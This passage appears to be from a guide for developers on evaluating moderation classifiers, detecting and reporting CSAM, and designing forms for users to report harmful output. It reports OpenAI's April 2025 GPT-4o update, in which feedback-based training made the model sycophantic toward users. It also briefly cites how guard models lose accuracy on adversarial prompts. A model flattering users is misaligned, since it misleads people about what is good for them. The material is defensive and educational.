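OpenAI's service detected almost nothing, but the test counts unqualified professional advice, misinformation, privacy violations and copyright infringement as harmful, and OpenAI has no category for any of them. The result therefore doesn't show that the service applies OpenAI's own policy badly. The researchers also cite OpenAI's original 2022 classifier, so they may have tested a version without today's "illicit" categories. Still, a service that correctly applies OpenAI's policy can miss nearly everything that a bank or a clinic wants to block.

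ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard comes mostly from its training data. When the researchers retrained it without the specialist part, its F1 on prompts fell to 85.3%, less than a point above WildGuard. Training examples from a specialist field therefore help developers in that field a great deal. But the researchers produced the specialist part in the same way as the test, starting from technical terms on Wikipedia, so it is less clear that ExpGuard would keep its lead on real questions from bank customers.

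Co-authors with banking experience checked the finance labels that three language models had assigned, and agreed closely with them. Choi and colleagues take this as support for the medical and legal labels too, but no doctor or lawyer checked those.

### Local languages and slang

People in Singapore often write in Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and local slang. Tan and colleagues, most of whom work for the government's technology agency, compared their own classifier, LionGuard 2, with six others. The table shows F1 scores on RabakBench, a Singaporean test set in four languages, and on BeaverTails, which is in English.

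| Classifier | BeaverTails | Singlish | Malay | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 65.4 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 76.4 | 69.6 | Not supported | 21.1 | Not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 54.6 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 48.7 |
| Model Armor | 51.3 | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67.0 | 60.6 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 73.0 |
| LionGuard 2 | 73.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |

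A developer who chose a service by its English score would pick Bedrock, which did worst in Chinese. Tan and colleagues list Malay and Tamil as unsupported by Bedrock, so they probably didn't test its Standard tier, which covers more languages. Model Armor had the lowest score in English and the highest in Tamil. OpenAI's service did about as well in Malay as in English but detected almost no harmful content in Tamil.

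LionGuard 2 had an advantage because it uses the same harm categories as RabakBench. The other classifiers also ran at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which may not suit them. Even so, the team's experiments suggest that local data matters most. A version trained only on Singaporean comments averaged an F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for one trained only on public English datasets. Training on both raised the score only to 81.5%.

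Typing mistakes can also lower a classifier's score. When the researchers added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case to the Singlish messages, OpenAI's score fell from 64.0% to 52.2%, while LionGuard 2's fell by 1.5 points.

A classifier can look better or worse on a translated English test set than it would on messages written by local people. ServiceNow's team translated an English test set into eight languages and found that AprielGuard's scores held up well in most of them. But translated English contains no Singlish. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to translate toxic comments into Malay and Tamil for training, and this made their classifier worse. They suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity.

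### Hidden insults and harmless prompts

Classifiers that rely on particular words tend to miss hate that avoids those words and to flag innocent messages that use them. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found both problems when they sent more than five million queries to five commercial services in 2024. In the table, Civil Comments contains mostly open hate speech, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains stereotypes and other implied insults. Half of the messages in each dataset are hateful.

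| Service | Open hate missed | Acceptable messages flagged | Implied hate missed | Acceptable messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Perspective API | 21% | 3% | 55% | 22% |
| OpenAI moderation | 26% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 28% | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| Google Natural Language API | 2% | 58% | 22% | 50% |

Every service missed a larger share of the implied hate than of the open hate. Google's missed the least open hate, but only because it flagged most messages, hateful or not. It flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people from another dataset, although half of them were acceptable. The services also over-flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, which repeats hateful language to oppose it. A homework app with the same weakness might block a pupil's essay on racism.

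These figures shouldn't be used to choose a product today, because the tests predate OpenAI's current model and covered different Amazon, Google and Microsoft products from Bedrock Guardrails, Model Armor and Azure AI Content Safety. The more lasting finding is about thresholds. On a third dataset, Perspective missed 75% of hateful texts, yet a random hateful text would have scored higher than a random acceptable one about 83% of the time. Perspective's scores separated the texts fairly well, but the threshold was too high for that material. A developer with labeled examples could have caught many of the missed texts by lowering it.

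XSTest, a set of 450 short prompts, tests whether classifiers flag safe text as harmful. Some of its prompts are safe but contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and others are harmful. Choi and colleagues measured an F1 of 57.6% for OpenAI's service, 67.1% for Azure's, 88.4% for Llama Guard 3 and 94.5% for WildGuard. F1 reflects both false alarms and missed violations, so a low score could come from either. The false positive rate measures only false alarms. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a rate of 4.8% for a guard model called Arbiter, which is good for prompts chosen to cause mistakes but would be far too high for everyday traffic.

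### Why benchmark scores don't transfer

Benchmarks and classifiers often define harm differently, so ServiceNow's team reduced all the categories to "safe" or "unsafe". That makes comparison possible, but it penalizes a classifier for missing kinds of harm it was never meant to detect. ShieldGemma targets only four kinds of harm, which helps explain its recall of 52%. The team had to write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, which has none built in. Its score therefore depends partly on that policy, and a developer with a better or worse one could get quite different results.

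Labels also cause trouble, because people disagree about what is harmful. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. On ToxicChat, ServiceNow measured an F1 of 0.81 for the loose mode and 0.63 for the strict one. On the first version of NVIDIA's Aegis dataset, the loose mode scored 0.76 and the strict one 0.92. The model was the same, so the difference must come from what each dataset's labelers counted as harmful.

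Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) also says that conflicting labels and categories are a problem when combining public datasets. When Alibaba's team relabeled such data for *YuFeng-XGuard*, some examples changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse, and the team dropped some of these, about 10% of the data. If a test set contains that many doubtful labels, a one- or two-point lead is very weak evidence that one guard model is more accurate than another.

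Language models now assign many of the labels, but this doesn't settle the disagreements. Wu and colleagues took the majority verdict of three models and sent an item to people only when none of the models in the majority could quote supporting text correctly. In Choi and colleagues' data, a question about arbitrage betting is labeled harmful, although the accompanying explanation includes the caveat that the practice isn't always illegal. A bank and the company behind a betting-advice app might reasonably disagree about that label.

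A classifier can also score well on a test because its makers trained it on that test or very similar data. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a guard model called CoLaGuard on data from four sources: WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Half of their ten tests come from the same sources. CoLaGuard's 8B version beat Llama Guard 3 by 22 points on ToxicChat prompts and 21 on WildGuard's, but lost by about 5 points on HarmBench and about 6 on OpenAI's moderation set, which were not among its training sources. Training and testing on separate parts of one dataset is accepted practice, but it rewards a model for learning that dataset's style and rules, which the developer's users don't follow.

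The same doubt applies to YuFeng-XGuard's strong results in Wu and colleagues' comparison. The unsafe prompts in that test come from the S-Eval dataset, which Alibaba's team also used as a foundation for training the model. The model may have learned from some of the test prompts or from very similar ones.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that one detector of attacks on language models had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on an unseen test. The two tests contain different kinds of prompts, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. More generally, guard models score much lower on unfamiliar adversarial prompts than on public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a gap of 57 percentage points for Qwen3Guard.

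Many test prompts also don't resemble what users type. GPT-4o wrote prompts for Choi and colleagues, and researchers wrote the HarmBench prompts to be harmful. In ServiceNow's comparison, every model caught at least 82% of HarmBench. On ToxicChat, whose prompts came from real users of a chatbot, F1 ranged from 0.42 to 0.81. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the HarmBench sample contains only harmful prompts. It therefore doesn't measure false alarms, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

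### Testing on an app's own traffic

A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing a classifier on messages from the app, with labels based on the app's own policy. The labelers shouldn't see the classifier's scores, which could influence them. It also helps to have two people label some of the same messages. If they disagree about one message in ten, the policy needs clearer wording before the developer concludes that the classifier is at fault.

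The simplest test uses a random sample. Suppose the developer labels 10,000 messages and finds 20 violations, of which the classifier caught 18. Its recall in the sample is 90%. But this figure rests on 20 messages, not 10,000, and with slightly different luck the classifier might have caught 15 or all 20. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true values that fit the result. One standard way to calculate it, known as the Wilson interval, is:

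(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured recall (0.9), *n* is the number of violations (20) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 70% to 97%. After 83 hours of labeling at 30 seconds a message, the developer knows only that the classifier misses between 3% and 30% of violations. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 140 violations, which means labeling about 70,000 messages.

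Sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately makes better use of the labelers' time. The app from the previous section handles a million messages a day, and at its higher threshold the classifier flags 2,498 of them. Suppose the developer labels 500 of the flagged messages and finds 300 violations. Those 500 labels are enough to estimate precision at 60%, with an interval of about 56% to 64%, which means the classifier has caught about 1,500 violations.

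Recall also depends on how many violations are among the 997,502 unflagged messages. The developer labels 5,000 of these and finds one violation. That rate suggests about 200 misses that day, which would put recall at 1,500 out of 1,700, or 88%. But finding one violation is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6 per 5,000 messages. The day's misses could therefore be anywhere from about 5 to 1,100, and recall anywhere from 57% to more than 99%. Even if the developer found no violations in the sample, the classifier could still have missed up to about 600.

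The developer can fix this by sampling by score band, as when checking calibration. Most misses should have scores not far below the threshold, so the developer labels a larger share of the messages in the higher bands. In this made-up example, the threshold is a raw score of 0.6 and the developer again labels 5,000 unflagged messages.

| Score | Messages that day | Labeled | Violations found | Estimated violations |
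|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more (flagged) | 2,498 | 500 | 300 | 1,499 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 7,502 | 1,000 | 40 | 300 |
| 0.02 to 0.2 | 90,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 180 |
| Below 0.02 | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

To get the last column, the developer multiplies the violations found by the number of messages in the band and divides by the number labeled. In the third band, each violation found represents 30 messages, so six represent 180. The raw counts would give a recall of 300 out of 346, or 87%. This is far too high because the sample contains a fifth of the flagged messages but only a tiny share of the others. The weighted estimate is 1,499 out of 1,979, or 76%, with an interval of about 69% to 82%.

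That interval assumes the lowest band contains almost no violations. A thousand clean messages can't establish this, because the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 2,700 more misses and a recall of only 32%. The fitness app's 600-calorie meal plans could well be in this band. The developer can search the band with a different tool, such as a keyword rule or a policy-reading guard model, and label a larger share of the messages that tool finds. User reports provide another check on recall.

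An app with a few hundred messages a day may see too few violations for any of these methods. Its owners can pool several months of traffic and write test messages for each rule in the policy. The written messages show whether the classifier can apply the rule, but they can't measure recall on real traffic, because the owners will mostly write violations they have already thought of. The owners should also set aside some of the labeled messages for the final test before choosing a threshold, because a threshold usually looks better on the messages used to choose it.

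A classifier can be accurate on average and still work badly for one group of users. Microsoft advises customers to check whether errors affect some groups more than others. Hartmann and colleagues tested for this without labeling any traffic, by changing only the group named in a neutral sentence and comparing the scores. If the homework app's classifier gives "My Muslim neighbor is coming to dinner" a higher hate score than the same sentence with "Christian", the developer has found a fault. The developer also needs a separate labeled sample for users who write in another language, as the Tamil results show.

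### Retesting after an update

Each new version of a classifier needs to be tested, even when its maker reports that it is more accurate. Some services let developers choose when to switch versions. Mistral's, for example, accepts a model name that includes the version, such as mistral-moderation-2603, although developers will eventually have to switch when the company retires that version.

The most efficient way to compare two versions is to run both on the same labeled messages and look only at those where the verdicts differ. Suppose the new version catches 12 violations that the old one missed and misses 4 that the old one caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. The developer should probably collect more examples before trusting the improvement, and read the 4 new misses straight away. If all 4 concern fasting, the fitness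 app has a problem even if the new version catches more violations overall.

The developer should make the same comparison on acceptable messages, because an update can raise recall by flagging more of everything. Old test messages also become less representative as users pick up new slang or the app adds features. Testing on a new sample of messages, selected by score, after each update and every few months in between will show changes in traffic that a fixed test set can't.

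## Detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material

Developers can't legally collect or generate a labeled sample of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to test defenses such as classifiers, because possessing it is illegal in most countries. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law also forbids red teaming a model (attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses) with CSAM, even if the material is simulated. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states for a safe harbor that would protect good-faith prevention work.

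According to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, US-based platforms with actual knowledge of apparent CSAM are legally required to report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline and passes reports to the police. According to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*, the REPORT Act of 2024 extended this requirement to child sex trafficking and online enticement, and raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly and willfully fail to report.

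An app can need these tools even if it never generates images. OpenAI has caught users uploading abuse images to ChatGPT and asking for detailed descriptions of them. If the fitness app started accepting photos of meals, users could upload abuse images there too.

### How hash matching works

Hash matching calculates a string of digits, called a hash, from an image and compares it with the hashes of images that specialists have already confirmed as CSAM. A developer can therefore search for known images without holding copies of them.

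An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so it would miss a resized copy of an image. A perceptual hash changes only a little when the image changes a little. A very simple version shrinks the image to a grid of 8 by 8 gray squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. The program compares the resulting 64-digit fingerprint with each one on the list and counts the digits that differ. Perhaps 3 digits will differ for a resized or compressed copy of a listed image, and usually around 32 for an unrelated image. If the developer sets the limit at 10, the program treats any image with 10 or fewer differences as a match.

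A higher limit catches more heavily altered copies but also produces more false matches. If fingerprints were random, an unrelated image would come within 10 digits of a given entry about once in 100 million comparisons. With 10 million entries on the list, about one unrelated image in ten would match at least one entry, so real systems need longer fingerprints than this one.

Hash matching can't find a newly generated image, because nobody has yet found it, confirmed it and added its hash to a list. NCMEC offers a list of hashes for AI-generated CSAM, but it only helps to find copies of images that someone has already reported. This gap matters more as images become easier to generate. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, says it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of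 2025.

### Classifiers for new images

A classifier can estimate whether an image shows abuse even if the image is not on any list. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build one. Some makers train directly on confirmed CSAM, which requires access through an organization such as NCMEC. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The combined method avoids training on illegal images, but it can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. Developers comparing products typically can't find out which method each one uses.

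Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, that Hive offers through its moderation service. The service converts an image or video into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding, so that Hive doesn't store any CSAM. In an example from Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference*, a file scores 0.98 for CSAM, 0.01 for pornography and 0.01 for anything else.

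False positives are a serious risk because CSAM is rare among the files scanned. Thorn's *2025 Impact* reports that its customers processed 415.3 billion files and found 5.3 million suspected CSAM files, or about one in 78,000. At that rate, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 78 files for every real one. An app that reported every flag automatically would accuse many innocent users and waste investigators' time.

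OpenAI released its own CSAM image classifier on November 16, 2026. NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier, which has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated from user uploads that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images for review than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones.

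Three companies tested the classifier early, but they measured different things, so their results aren't comparable. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, a measure of precision that leaves out the less certain flags. SafetyKit measured recall on drawings and animations that sexualize children, and the classifier detected 90% of cases. The company behind the video tool invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier.

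OpenAI also published a model card, which describes how the classifier was built and how well it works. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), it is the first for any CSAM classifier. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points to a serious weakness disclosed in the card. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% of those in the other racial groups reported. ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

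Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. One of them is the president of ROOST, OpenAI's partner, but their main argument is sound: no other maker publishes a model card, so a developer who rejected OpenAI's classifier over this gap couldn't tell whether the replacement had a worse one.

### What a small developer can get

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists most of the available tools. Some supply only one part of a hash-matching system, either the software that calculates and compares fingerprints or the list of fingerprints to compare them with. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation, helps smaller companies get access to the tools through its free Pathways program.

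| Tool | What it finds | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA (Microsoft) | Known images, with a separate hash list | Eligible companies can apply for a sublicense through Pathways |
| PDQ (Meta) | Known images, with a separate hash list | OpenAI's guide gives none |
| CSAI Match (YouTube) | Known videos | OpenAI's guide gives none |
| NCMEC's hash lists | Known CSAM, other exploitative content and AI-generated CSAM, with separate matching software | Developers contact NCMEC's team for service providers |
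| Image Intercept (IWF) | Known images | For eligible small businesses and startups; needs little technical skill |
| Safer (Thorn) | Known and new images and videos, and signs of exploitation in text | Commercial product |
| Content Safety API (Google) | New images and videos, ranked by priority for review | Free to approved organizations |
| CSAM image classifier (OpenAI) | New images | Free to approved organizations |

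To get approval for one of the free classifiers, an organization needs a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. This could rule out many small apps, but ROOST's free review console, Coop, handles both reviewing and reporting. It also connects to hash matching and to Google's and OpenAI's classifiers. The developer has to host Coop, and someone has to look at the flagged images. OpenAI advises companies to train reviewers, look after their well-being and limit their exposure to the material. The two people behind the fitness app may be better off not accepting uploads.

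OpenAI tells developers never to submit known CSAM, and not to send suspected CSAM to omni-moderation-latest, its general moderation model. That model's category for sexual content involving minors does not cover images.

The app should run hash matching first and send any matching image straight to its review and reporting process, without passing it to a classifier or chatbot. If nothing matches, the CSAM classifier can check the image. Only images that pass both checks should go on to the general moderation service and the app's main model. OpenAI's CSAM classifier accepts only separate image requests, so the app can't run it through inline moderation.

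### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance compares

Both companies hold developers responsible for preventing abuse in their apps, and both recommend Safer, the IWF and Pathways. OpenAI's guide is the more practical of the two. Its checklist for developers starts with banning child exploitation in the app's terms and linking every upload to a user. It also recommends a written plan for who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases and who can ban a user. Riskier products, such as image editors and livestreaming apps, should add risk assessments before launch and several layers of detection.

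Anthropic's guide is shorter and leaves more of the design to the developer. It requires no particular vendor and says there is no single correct architecture. It states the US reporting duty outright, whereas OpenAI's guide tells developers to register with NCMEC or a local hotline and notes that obligations vary by country. For developers outside the United States, Anthropic's guide points to a directory of national hotlines kept by INHOPE, an international network. Neither guide says how long to keep evidence or how to store it lawfully, so a developer should ask a lawyer before turning on detection.

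OpenAI says that if a child reports that sexual images of them are on the platform, the app should direct them to NCMEC's Take It Down service or, in the UK, to Report Remove. If a child is in immediate danger, the developer should contact emergency services. The homework app would need both procedures, since its users are 11 to 16. Anthropic has separate guidelines for apps that serve minors, with measures such as age verification and content filtering. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse.

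Providers detect some CSAM themselves, but developers shouldn't rely on it. OpenAI notifies a developer when it sees a user trying to upload or generate CSAM, and gives the developer a chance to ban that user. A safety identifier makes it much easier to find that user's account. If the pattern persists, OpenAI bans the developer. Anthropic also monitors API use for violations, but Anthropic (2026) describes hash matching and CSAM classifiers only on its first-party services, such as the Claude app. A developer who sends users' images to Claude can't assume that Anthropic will run the same checks.

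### What the report counts mean

OpenAI filed 947 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2024. OpenAI says it filed 75,027 in the first half of 2025, 79 times as many. Its *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier.

These are counts of reports, not of children or offenders. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and it counts supplemental reports that add information to serious cases. It reports requests for CSAM as well as uploads. The totals would rise if ChatGPT gained users, accepted more images or got better detection, even if each user were no more likely to attempt abuse. OpenAI's figures don't separate these causes from one another or from a possible real increase in abuse.

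Changes in the law can also increase the number of reports. NCMEC received 5,976 reports of child sex trafficking in the first half of 2024 and 62,891 in the same period of 2025, an increase it attributes to the REPORT Act. ROOST expects that better tools could also increase reporting, because thousands of registered companies currently report little or nothing.

The national figures for AI are even harder to interpret. NCMEC's *The work never stops* counts 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, of which more than 1.5 million had some link to generative AI. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of those, and none contained information that investigators could act on. According to MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material*, Amazon had been scanning data collected to train its models, including data from the public web. A match there shows that the dataset contained an abuse image,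 not that anyone used AI to make it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reports that researchers found companies tick the reporting form's "Generative AI" checkbox for different reasons.

Anthropic filed 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. It breaks its figures down by detection method, which makes them more informative than OpenAI's.

| Source of report | Reports | Share of total |
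|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 | 83.7% |
| Classifier for new CSAM | 2,018 | 13.4% |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 | 1.3% |
| Not explained | 254 | 1.7% |

The three published parts total 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't account for the other 254. Even so, the breakdown suggests a company using only hash matching would have missed a substantial number of cases. It doesn't show that hash matching is more accurate than the classifier, because nobody knows how many new images the classifier missed.

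OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the same period, but this is weak evidence of which company's products attract more abuse, because Claude doesn't produce photorealistic images or video and the companies have different numbers of users. They may also count differently.

None of these totals measures accuracy. To calculate precision, outsiders would need to know how many reports NCMEC or the police confirmed, and neither company publishes that. Anthropic reports that 42,000 of 398,000 appeals against account bans succeeded in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers bans for every reason. Recall is even harder to measure, because nobody can count the abuse that every tool missed.

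François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF keep a secure set of confirmed CSAM and test classifiers that developers submit, so that no one else needs access to the illegal images. Developers would receive only the results, broken down by type of content and demographic group. In its model card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

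## Designing a way for users to report harmful output

User reports can reveal harmful output that a classifier misses, and many apps must have a reporting feature to be listed in an app store. Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires Google Play apps that generate content with AI to let users report or flag offensive content without leaving the app. Google adds that developers should use the reports to improve their filtering and moderation.

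### Who requires a reporting channel

Google's rule covers apps in which a chatbot is a central feature, apps that generate images from text, speech or other images, and apps that create voice or video recordings of real people. For now, Google exempts apps that only host AI content, apps that only summarize material AI didn't generate, and productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, for example by suggesting email drafts. The fitness app and the homework app fall under the rule because people use them mainly to talk to the chatbot. A running tracker that suggests a title for each run is harder to classify, because it uses AI to improve an existing feature but isn't obviously a productivity app.

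Google's examples of forbidden content include sexual deepfakes, recordings that help scammers, encouragement of self-harm, false election material, fake official documents and malicious code. A reporting form that offers only "offensive" as a reason would leave out much of what Google expects developers to prevent.

The most relevant rule for iPhone apps is 1.2 in Apple's *App Review Guidelines*. It requires a filter for objectionable material, a way to report offensive content with "timely responses to concerns", a way to block abusive users, and published contact information. An older version applied to apps with "user-generated content", so developers had to guess whether a chatbot's answers counted. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, reports that Apple revised the rule on October 16, 2026 to cover apps that let users create or generate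 content, including "AI content creation apps". Developers who don't fix violations after a notice may be breaking Apple's code of conduct, and Apple can remove them from the App Store.

OpenAI's advice to developers on reporting is looser than Google's rule. It suggests a listed email address or a ticket form, which a person should monitor and respond to as appropriate. An email address alone would follow OpenAI's advice but probably not Google's rule, because writing an email usually means leaving the app.

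None of the three companies explains in this guidance what a good report form looks like. Google's *Best Practices to Safeguard AI-Generated Content* covers testing, filters and classifiers but not the form.

### Ratings, safety reports and legal notices

Users send three kinds of message about an AI answer: quality ratings to show whether they liked it, safety reports to warn that it is harmful, and legal notices to assert that content is illegal. The developer has to handle each kind differently. A legal notice can place duties and deadlines on the company that receives it.

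| Message | Example from the fitness app | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rating | "These recipes are boring." | Counts it and looks for trends |
| Safety report | "It gave my sister a 600-calorie diet." | Has a person read it soon |
| Legal notice | "This meal plan copies a chapter of my cookbook." | Records who sent it, when and about what, and checks which legal duties apply |

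If a thumbs-down is the only way to send all three, the developer will have trouble finding the serious ones. If the app gets 1,000 thumbs-downs a week and five of them concern harm, reading every conversation at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. Reading a random 50 instead would miss all five harmful cases about 77% of the time. A bare thumbs-down from the author of the cookbook also wouldn't include a name or an explanation, so the developer may not realize that it is a legal complaint.

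Three separate buttons would create problems too, because users would have to classify their complaint before making it, and most don't know whether a bad answer is also illegal. It is easier to let users start a report in one or two obvious places and then sort the reports by the reasons users select.

The developer should also keep the three kinds of message separate when using them to change the app. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, is the best-known example of user ratings making a model worse. During one stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened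 the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI didn't measure how much the thumbs data contributed, and it named changes to memory and the use of fresher data as other possible causes.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because it had done well in a small trial that compared thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. The company later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the metrics look good. OpenAI had written earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

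User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the fault, so developers should still listen to users while remembering that they can like an answer that is bad for them. A small developer can make OpenAI's mistake without training a model. If the owners of the fitness app compare two sets of instructions for the chatbot by their thumbs-up rates, the version that accepts any calorie target may get a higher rate than the one that questions low targets. They should count safety reports separately for each version and read a sample of the answers before choosing.

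### What Frik and colleagues found

The most detailed evidence on how to design such a form comes from the study by Frik and colleagues, a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay. The team began by inspecting 40 products, most of them popular, as they stood in March 2025. Eight had no feedback mechanism, including Yelp's AI assistant, Walmart's customer service chatbot and one of eBay's own tools. The team recorded how the other 32 collected feedback, from the wording of the buttons to whether users needed to log in.

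Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, rated 12 of the products on 11 criteria, such as how easy the form was to find and whether it invited reports of bias or harm. Each employee rated three products on a four-point scale, so each product got about six ratings. Dedicated AI tools such as ChatGPT did no better overall than AI features on shopping sites.

Finally, the researchers built a prototype and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers use it. They gave each person an imaginary problem, such as a biased or offensive answer, and asked them to report it while thinking aloud.

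All 13 users noticed thumbs icons placed below the AI's output, but some missed them when they lay on top of a generated image. The thumbs worked well for unhelpful answers. For more serious problems, some users passed over them and looked for a report option in a menu or a link to customer support. Some expected to complain to the chatbot itself. The alternatives did worse. A text link without thumbs was easier to miss, a five-star scale made people think harder than they wanted to, and a flag next to the thumbs left some wondering how it differed from a thumbs-down.

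In the existing products, some feedback options appeared only when the user hovered over an answer, pressed and held it, or opened a menu. The phone versions usually took more steps than the websites, and a few had no way to send feedback. Google's rule applies to the phone app, so a developer whose website has an excellent form could still be violating it.

Many forms also gave users no obvious way to report harm. The lists of reasons always covered output quality, such as accuracy or relevance, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some forms put those options on a second level of the list. Users who don't see harm on the list may not realize that the company wants to hear about it.

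Most of the 13 users liked having a list of reasons and considered eight a reasonable number. The wording caused more trouble. "Unsafe" made people think mainly of physical danger, not harassment or bullying. Most couldn't imagine when they would choose "Legal or copyright issue", and they doubted that they could judge what was legal. Some thought a text box labeled "Do you have any other feedback?" was only for problems missing from the list, and some took a small box to mean that the company wanted a short answer.

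These findings are good enough to guide a first design, but they come from a narrow group. The 13 users were between 36 and 70 years old, and five of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year. The homework app's users are 11 to 16 and may react differently. Nobody in the test was reporting real harm, and a frightened or angry person may have less patience with a form. The study measured what people noticed, understood and preferred, but not whether the new form brought in more reports or more useful ones.

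The inspection covered only free services in English, mostly from large companies with more designers and lawyers than a small developer has. Frik and colleagues chose the products to find common design problems, not to estimate how widespread they are, so the eight without a reporting mechanism don't show that a fifth of all AI products lack one. eBay funded the work, employed two of the four authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. The researchers from outside eBay ran the user tests themselves to limit bias.

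### A model form

The following form adapts these findings to the fitness app. Nobody has tested this exact version.

An app can place thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons labeled "Share feedback" below each answer, next to a menu that includes "Report a problem". The report form asks what is wrong with the answer and lets users choose all the options that apply: encourages something harmful, such as extreme dieting or self-harm; offensive or biased; sexual or otherwise inappropriate; wrong or misleading; left out something important; technical problem; possible legal, copyright or privacy issue; or other. This question is optional, as is a five-line text box for details. The form tells users that the company will receive the answer and the message before it, links to an explanation of who can see them, and has an unchecked box for sending the rest of the conversation. After a safety report,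 the app thanks the user and says that a member of staff will read the report but can't reply to everyone. It also gives a helpline number and tells the user to contact the emergency services if someone is in danger now. A form on the app's website lets people report, without logging in, something the app made that affects them or someone they know.

#### The entry point

Thumbs are familiar, take one tap and were easy for the eBay users to find below an answer. But some people don't associate them with serious problems, so users need a second way to open the form. Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" option, for example in a menu. Some users looked for one there, but others wouldn't think to open the menu. A flag icon outside the menu is easier to see, but it confused people when it was next to the thumbs. The words "Report a problem" might work better there than a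 flag, though they would take up some space on a small screen. A developer could test this with a few users.

In this design, both routes open the same form, so a user who picks the less suitable one can still report the problem. The app should record a thumbs-down only when the user chose it. Otherwise, reports of harm would also lower the answer's quality rating.

Someone who types "that's dangerous advice" into the chat may believe they have reported it. The developer could treat such messages as reports, but would need a reliable way to tell complaints from ordinary conversation. A simpler option is to have the chatbot reply with a link to the reporting form and make clear that nobody has received a report yet.

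#### The reasons

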